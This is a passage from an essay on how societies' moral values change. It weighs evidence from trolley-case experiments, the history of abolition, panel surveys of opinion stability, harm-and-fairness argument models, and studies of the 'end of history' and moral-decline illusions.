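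One argument for the theory is that reasoning changes moral beliefs in general. Kumar and Campbell support this with three papers on how the order of trolley cases affects people's judgements. They suggest that people are trying to treat like cases alike. Rehren and Blunden reply that psychologists have other explanations for the effect, and that we may learn little about slavery or sexism from trolley cases. The effect is also small. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, it was about half a point on a seven-point scale, a much smaller change than ceasing to believe that slavery is just. Small shifts might add up over the years, but only if people reason about morality often and the shifts last. Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed people for long enough to show this.

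The other argument is that reasoning explains particular episodes, such as abolition. A historian would first have to show that better information or moral speeches changed people's beliefs. Suppose that over 20 years, 40% of a town learned how slave ships worked and 40% turned against the trade. These may not have been the same people. Even if they were, some may have turned against the trade before they read about the ships. Or a third factor, such as rising prosperity or pressure from neighbours, may have caused both changes. And if the information did change their minds, it may have done so by arousing sympathy rather than through reasoning. Psychologists who study how contact between groups reduces prejudice find that lower anxiety and greater empathy matter more than knowledge.

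Rehren and Blunden consider this second line of argument unworkable for now, because nobody collected the necessary data at the time. That seems right for any claim about what most people were thinking in 1790. Opinion surveys can help only with more recent changes.

Defenders of reasoning have better evidence than trolley problems, such as the university classes on eating meat. Those classes changed what some students thought and bought, but that doesn't show that arguments have changed the values of a whole nation.

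They can also retreat to a weaker claim. Rehren and Blunden discuss reasoning only as a direct cause that changes many minds by itself, but it might convince a few people, whose view then spreads through law, prestige or conformity. In 1785, for example, Thomas Clarkson entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He won, and on the road to London he decided that if what he had written was true, someone should end the slave trade. He became a tireless organiser for the abolition movement. His case shows how an argument could matter without persuading most people, though it doesn't prove what caused abolition.

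Anderson's claim that only disruption forces real change needs the same kinds of evidence, but she infers it from historical episodes that lack such data. Rehren and Blunden note that theories like hers are also empirical, though historians and economists may be better placed than psychologists to test them.

As with the origins of one person's values, the cause of a change in a society's values doesn't settle whether the change was an improvement, but it does affect what the change is evidence for. If people turned against slavery because of wartime embarrassment, the fact that they did is no evidence that the arguments against it were good.

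### The problem of hindsight

Talk of moral progress went out of fashion after the atrocities of the twentieth century, but Sauer (2025) observes in *Trust the Process* that it has revived over the past ten years or so. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) discusses whether judgements of progress face any special problem even for people who accept that some moral standards are valid. One such problem is that philosophers who write about progress usually discuss abolition, women's rights and the acceptance of gay people, which they chose because they already approved of the results. A theory that fits all these cases may describe how societies improve, or only how they come to agree with present-day philosophers. Eugenics therefore belongs in the sample, since its supporters also had petitions, experts and a sense of moral discovery.

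Much of the record also comes from the side that won. Clarkson published his history of abolition in 1808, a year after the Act, and he is the source for the story of his decision on the road. The Gresham College lecture *How to Place Slavery into British Identity* calls the abolitionists "master propagandists" and says their version of events encouraged the British to forget how much they had done to develop slavery.

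Knowing that abolition succeeded also makes its success look inevitable. Brown thinks the history of abolition suggests that moral progress is far from inevitable, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast. If he is right, slavery could have lasted much longer, and people brought up with it might now regard the campaign of the 1780s as a fad.

Abolition could still have been a true discovery rather than a mere change of taste, even if it came about by luck. But our approval of it is poor evidence that it was, since we would probably have approved of slavery if it had survived. The advertisements for runaways are better evidence. Slaveholders printed them before anyone knew how the dispute would end, and historians in a world that had kept slavery would still have to explain why so many supposedly contented people had run away.

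## Surveys of how values change over time

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later the view was so rare that the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, dropped the question. Researchers can often use surveys to find out who changed their minds in recent decades, but there are no polls of what the British thought about slavery in 1790.

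Opinion on interracial marriage could have shifted in two ways. Supporters of laws against it may have changed their minds, or they may have kept their view until they died, while younger people grew up without it. In the second case, nobody corrected a value, because nobody gave one up. Similarly, someone who never valued obedience has no mistake of his own to correct, though his parents may have raised him differently because they had come to doubt that obedience was important.

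### Asking the same people three times

In most surveys, researchers question new people each time. They can still compare people born in the 1940s, for example, across successive surveys, but individual changes in opposite directions cancel out in the group's average. To see how individuals change, researchers need to question the same people again, in what is called a panel. Two rounds are not enough, because someone who gives a different answer the second time may have changed her mind or may just have been in a different mood.

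The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used three rounds, about two years apart, to compare two models. In the active updating model, a person starts from her last answer and adds whatever has influenced her since, so changes tend to last. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed tendency, and influences move her away from it only for a while. Kiley and Vaisey predicted the third answer, y₃, from the first two:

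E(y₃) = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The important number is φ, the share of the weight given to the second answer. Suppose a woman rates the importance of obedience at 5 out of 5 and two years later at 3. With α set to 0 and β to 1 for simplicity, the best guess for her third answer is 3 if she has updated her view (φ = 1). If she has a settled view, both answers are equally good evidence of it (φ = 0.5), and the best guess is 4.

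Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of them, and most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For the question of whether abortion should be legal after rape, φ was 0.62, higher than most. Of the 2,259 people who answered that question three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If all 257 had been wavering around a settled view, about 129 would have repeated the new answer in the third round, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey concluded that about 18 people had made a lasting change.

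The better estimate is that about 37 people really changed, which is still less than 2% of the sample. Half of them would have repeated their new answer even if they had only been wavering, so the surplus of 18 includes only the other half. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting changes involved less than 1% of people on most questions and never more than 5%, and these figures would still be small if doubled.

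There were exceptions. All six questions about gay rights showed updating, during years when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana also rose a great deal, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to generational replacement. People also made more lasting changes in churchgoing and party membership, where other people help them sustain the change. Views on whether children should obey or think for themselves showed some updating too, which Kiley and Vaisey suggest may come from having children. The father would be in a small minority.

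Their method cannot distinguish a person who misreads a question from one whose opinion changes temporarily, so misreadings pull φ towards 0.5. If everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, α would absorb the shift and φ would not reflect it. Small changes can also add up. If 1% of adults permanently changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, support for a view would move by 20 percentage points in 40 years, even if the population stayed the same.

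### Does the pattern hold up?

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) returned to the same questions with a method designed to reproduce all three answers, not just the last one. They counted each question in each panel as a separate case, for a total of 536. The settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading newspapers, going to bars and having a gun at home. This strengthens the statistical argument, but it isn't an independent replication because the researchers and the data were the same.

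A German team, Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021), collected new data for *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*. They put 47 questions to about 400 people and found even less updating than in the United States. But they waited only two or three months between rounds, which gave people little time to change.

Some sociologists think this debate has concentrated too much on whether people change and too little on how much. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, examined 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. They found that change within individuals was common but usually small. In the United States, it was less common among college graduates than among people without a degree, which is some evidence against the idea that education makes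 people keep revising their views.

Adults might also keep their views because their circumstances stay the same, an explanation that Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, attributes to the sociologist Philipp Lersch and others. If so, people's views should change when their circumstances do. Keskintürk tested this with German, Swiss and British panels to see how political views changed after people married, had a first child, lost a spouse through divorce or death, started work, became unemployed or retired. The median effect was about one hundredth of the scale. Starting work had larger effects on a few questions, mostly about immigration and trust.

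Keskintürk found that having a first child had only a small effect on people's views on matters such as public spending and immigration. This is surprising because having a first child was L. A. Paul's main example of a transformative experience. But a new mother may reorder nearly everything she cares about without changing her views on such matters.

These studies suggest that generational replacement accounts for much but not all of the change in public opinion. They provide little evidence about whether people correct their values, because Kiley and Vaisey count any lasting change as updating, whatever caused it. Even a change produced by torture would count if it lasted.

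### Arguments from harm and fairness

In 2019, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues proposed that opinion moves in one direction rather than the other because of the kinds of argument available to each side. They started from research suggesting that American liberals judge moral questions mainly by harm and fairness, whereas conservatives also give weight to authority, loyalty and purity.

Suppose one side defends same-sex marriage as fair and the other attacks it as a threat to tradition. A conservative may find either argument persuasive, but a liberal will usually respond only to the first. More liberals will therefore switch towards supporting same-sex marriage than away from it, and conservatives will hear it defended more often. Strimling and colleagues used a formal model of this process to predict that positions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness would be more popular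 among liberals, would gain support among both liberals and conservatives, and would gain it faster the greater their advantage in these arguments.

To measure this advantage, they asked American volunteers online which kinds of moral argument applied to each position, but not whether those arguments were sound. They then compared the answers for opposing positions. For example, if 70% of volunteers thought that harm and fairness arguments applied to one position and 20% thought they applied to its opposite, the first would have an advantage of about 50 points.

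The researchers compared these scores with 44 years of answers to the General Social Survey and reported that all three predictions held with high accuracy. The comparison covered 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. The model also helps to explain why some opinions hardly change. Nautilus quotes the researchers as saying that support for gay rights and for gender and racial equality has grown faster than support for abortion rights, affirmative action or suicide, where considerations of harm and fairness are much less clear-cut.

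The researchers measured the arguments after most of the change had happened. By then, decades of campaigning might have taught Americans to see gay rights as a matter of fairness, so the scores could partly result from the trend they are supposed to explain. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) partly answers this objection. In the United States and Britain, people gave similar scores whether they were young or old, liberal or conservative, and similar surveys in Israel and Brazil also agreed. That agreement is harder to attribute to one country's campaigns. The surveys show that people in all four countries connect the same arguments with the same positions, but they don't show that opinion in those countries is moving in the same direction.

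Some evidence supports the mechanism itself. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments from care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from authority, loyalty and purity mostly persuaded conservatives. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who often discussed politics were more likely to hold liberal opinions on moral issues, but that discussion made little difference among conservatives. This fits the theory only partly, because discussion should eventually move conservatives too. The result among liberals may also reflect that those with firm opinions enjoy talking about them.

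Other findings make the theory harder to accept as an account of how individuals change their minds. Luttrell and Togans (2021) review experiments in which people resisted both persuasive arguments and group pressure more strongly when they saw an issue as moral. If that is generally true, moral opinions should be among the slowest to change. The theory could still hold if arguments work mainly on people who haven't made up their minds, such as the young. Kiley and Vaisey found that age made a consistent difference on only 22 questions, but on most of those, people aged 30 or under updated more. Argument and generational replacement would then be parts of the same process, in which each generation settles on whichever view had the more widely persuasive arguments when its members were young.

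### Shared values or persuasive arguments?

On one reading, Strimling and colleagues found that people correct their opinions using shared values. For example, a conservative who cares about fairness might notice that a law she supports is unfair and stop supporting it. Taylor recommended this kind of argument, which starts from something the person already accepts. This reading would also explain why opinion moves in the same direction among people who agree about little else.

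On the other reading, some arguments spread because they appeal to more people, whether or not they are sound. Strimling and colleagues describe the result as the "cultural evolutionary success" of certain positions, and a position can succeed in this sense without being better. Eugenicists also argued from harm, saying that sterilisation would prevent suffering, so eugenics might have had a considerable advantage if volunteers had scored the arguments in 1925.

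People may also cite harm because it persuades others, whatever their own reasons. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes a study by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, who found that people often use arguments about harm strategically in debates about women's control over their own bodies. A strategic argument can still be sound, but we can infer less from its popularity about what convinced the people who use it.

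Researchers could separate the two readings by looking for positions whose supporters rely on false claims about harm. If those positions gained support as quickly as positions based on true claims, and kept it after the facts were widely known, we would have reason to think that appeal mattered more than truth. If they gained support and then lost it, people would at least be correcting their factual beliefs.

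Even that test would not settle one dispute. In the Institute for Futures Studies' account of the 2025 experiment, *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling says the debate has a "built-in moral tilt". A liberal may welcome the tilt as the influence of the values that matter most, while a conservative may reply that authority and loyalty matter too, and that arguments based on them lose only because half of the audience has stopped listening.

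### Predicting one's own changes

In *The end of history illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. People of all ages said they had changed a lot but expected to change relatively little. People in their thirties, for example, seem to underestimate how much they will change, because they expect less change than people in their forties report.

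If that is right, people have reason to be humble about the values they now consider final. But Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves, not on measurements of how much they had changed. Perhaps people predict future change well and exaggerate how much they changed in the past. Minutes after answering a question, people can sincerely defend an answer they never gave, so it is hard to trust their memories of what they valued ten years ago.

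Harris and Busseri avoided part of this problem in 2019 by using a panel of American adults who predicted how satisfied they would be with their lives in ten years and then, nine years later, reported how satisfied they were. Most were accurate or expected *too much* change. Quoidbach and colleagues replied that this analysis addressed average trends, not differences between individuals, and *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020) disputes that reply. In any case, a person's satisfaction can change while her values stay the same.

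No such panel has settled the question for values, but Kiley and Vaisey's results make Jarrett's doubt more plausible. If adults rarely make lasting changes to their opinions, those who expect to change little may be right, and those who remember changing a lot may be wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because their panels lasted four years and covered mostly social and political questions. Still, someone who remembers outgrowing their old values may have held much the same values all along.

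### The belief that morality is declining

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) used survey answers from more than 12 million people and found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and have believed so for at least 70 years. The Prindle Institute (2023) puts the share who see a decline at 84%. Yet people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality, and their reports of how others have treated them recently, have stayed about the same over the decades.

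Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the belief in moral decline to two biases. People hear more bad news than good about strangers, and the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones, so people seem to have been kinder in the past. As this explanation predicts, people see less decline, or none, when they think about people they know well or about times before they were born. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* also found that people believe in a decline, but this doesn't show that they are wrong.

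Whether they are wrong depends on the ratings. *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, a critical reply from Astral Codex Ten, considers whether people are perceiving a real decline or are biased. If people's standards fell along with their conduct, they might give their neighbours the same rating every year, just as a teacher who marks pupils against the rest of the class reports the same average however much the class has learned. Questions about particular acts are less open to this objection. One survey asked how often people had carried a stranger's shopping or luggage in the past year, which they can count without deciding how kind people ought to be.

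But such questions track only the conduct the researchers chose to count. Harvard Gazette's *Moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023) reports that Mastroianni found kindness, honesty and civility to be stable or perhaps increasing. A grandmother who thinks morality has declined because children answer back and couples live together unmarried may agree that strangers are as helpful as ever. She disagrees with Mastroianni about which trends are moral ones, not about the trends themselves, so more years of data would not show which of them is right.

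### What a forecast can't tell anyone

Strimling and colleagues have also published predictions of how opinion will move on the issues they studied. Suppose they correctly forecast that 80% of Americans will accept assisted suicide by 2050. A doctor who opposes it today would learn that she will probably be outnumbered, but she would not yet have a reason to change her mind. Similarly, a supporter of interracial marriage in 1940 should not have changed his mind just because most people opposed it.

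The forecast would count against her only if the process changing people's opinions tends to lead them to better values. She could ask whether the arguments gaining support identify a harm she has overlooked. If they do, that harm is her reason to reconsider, and it would be just as good a reason if opinion were moving the other way.
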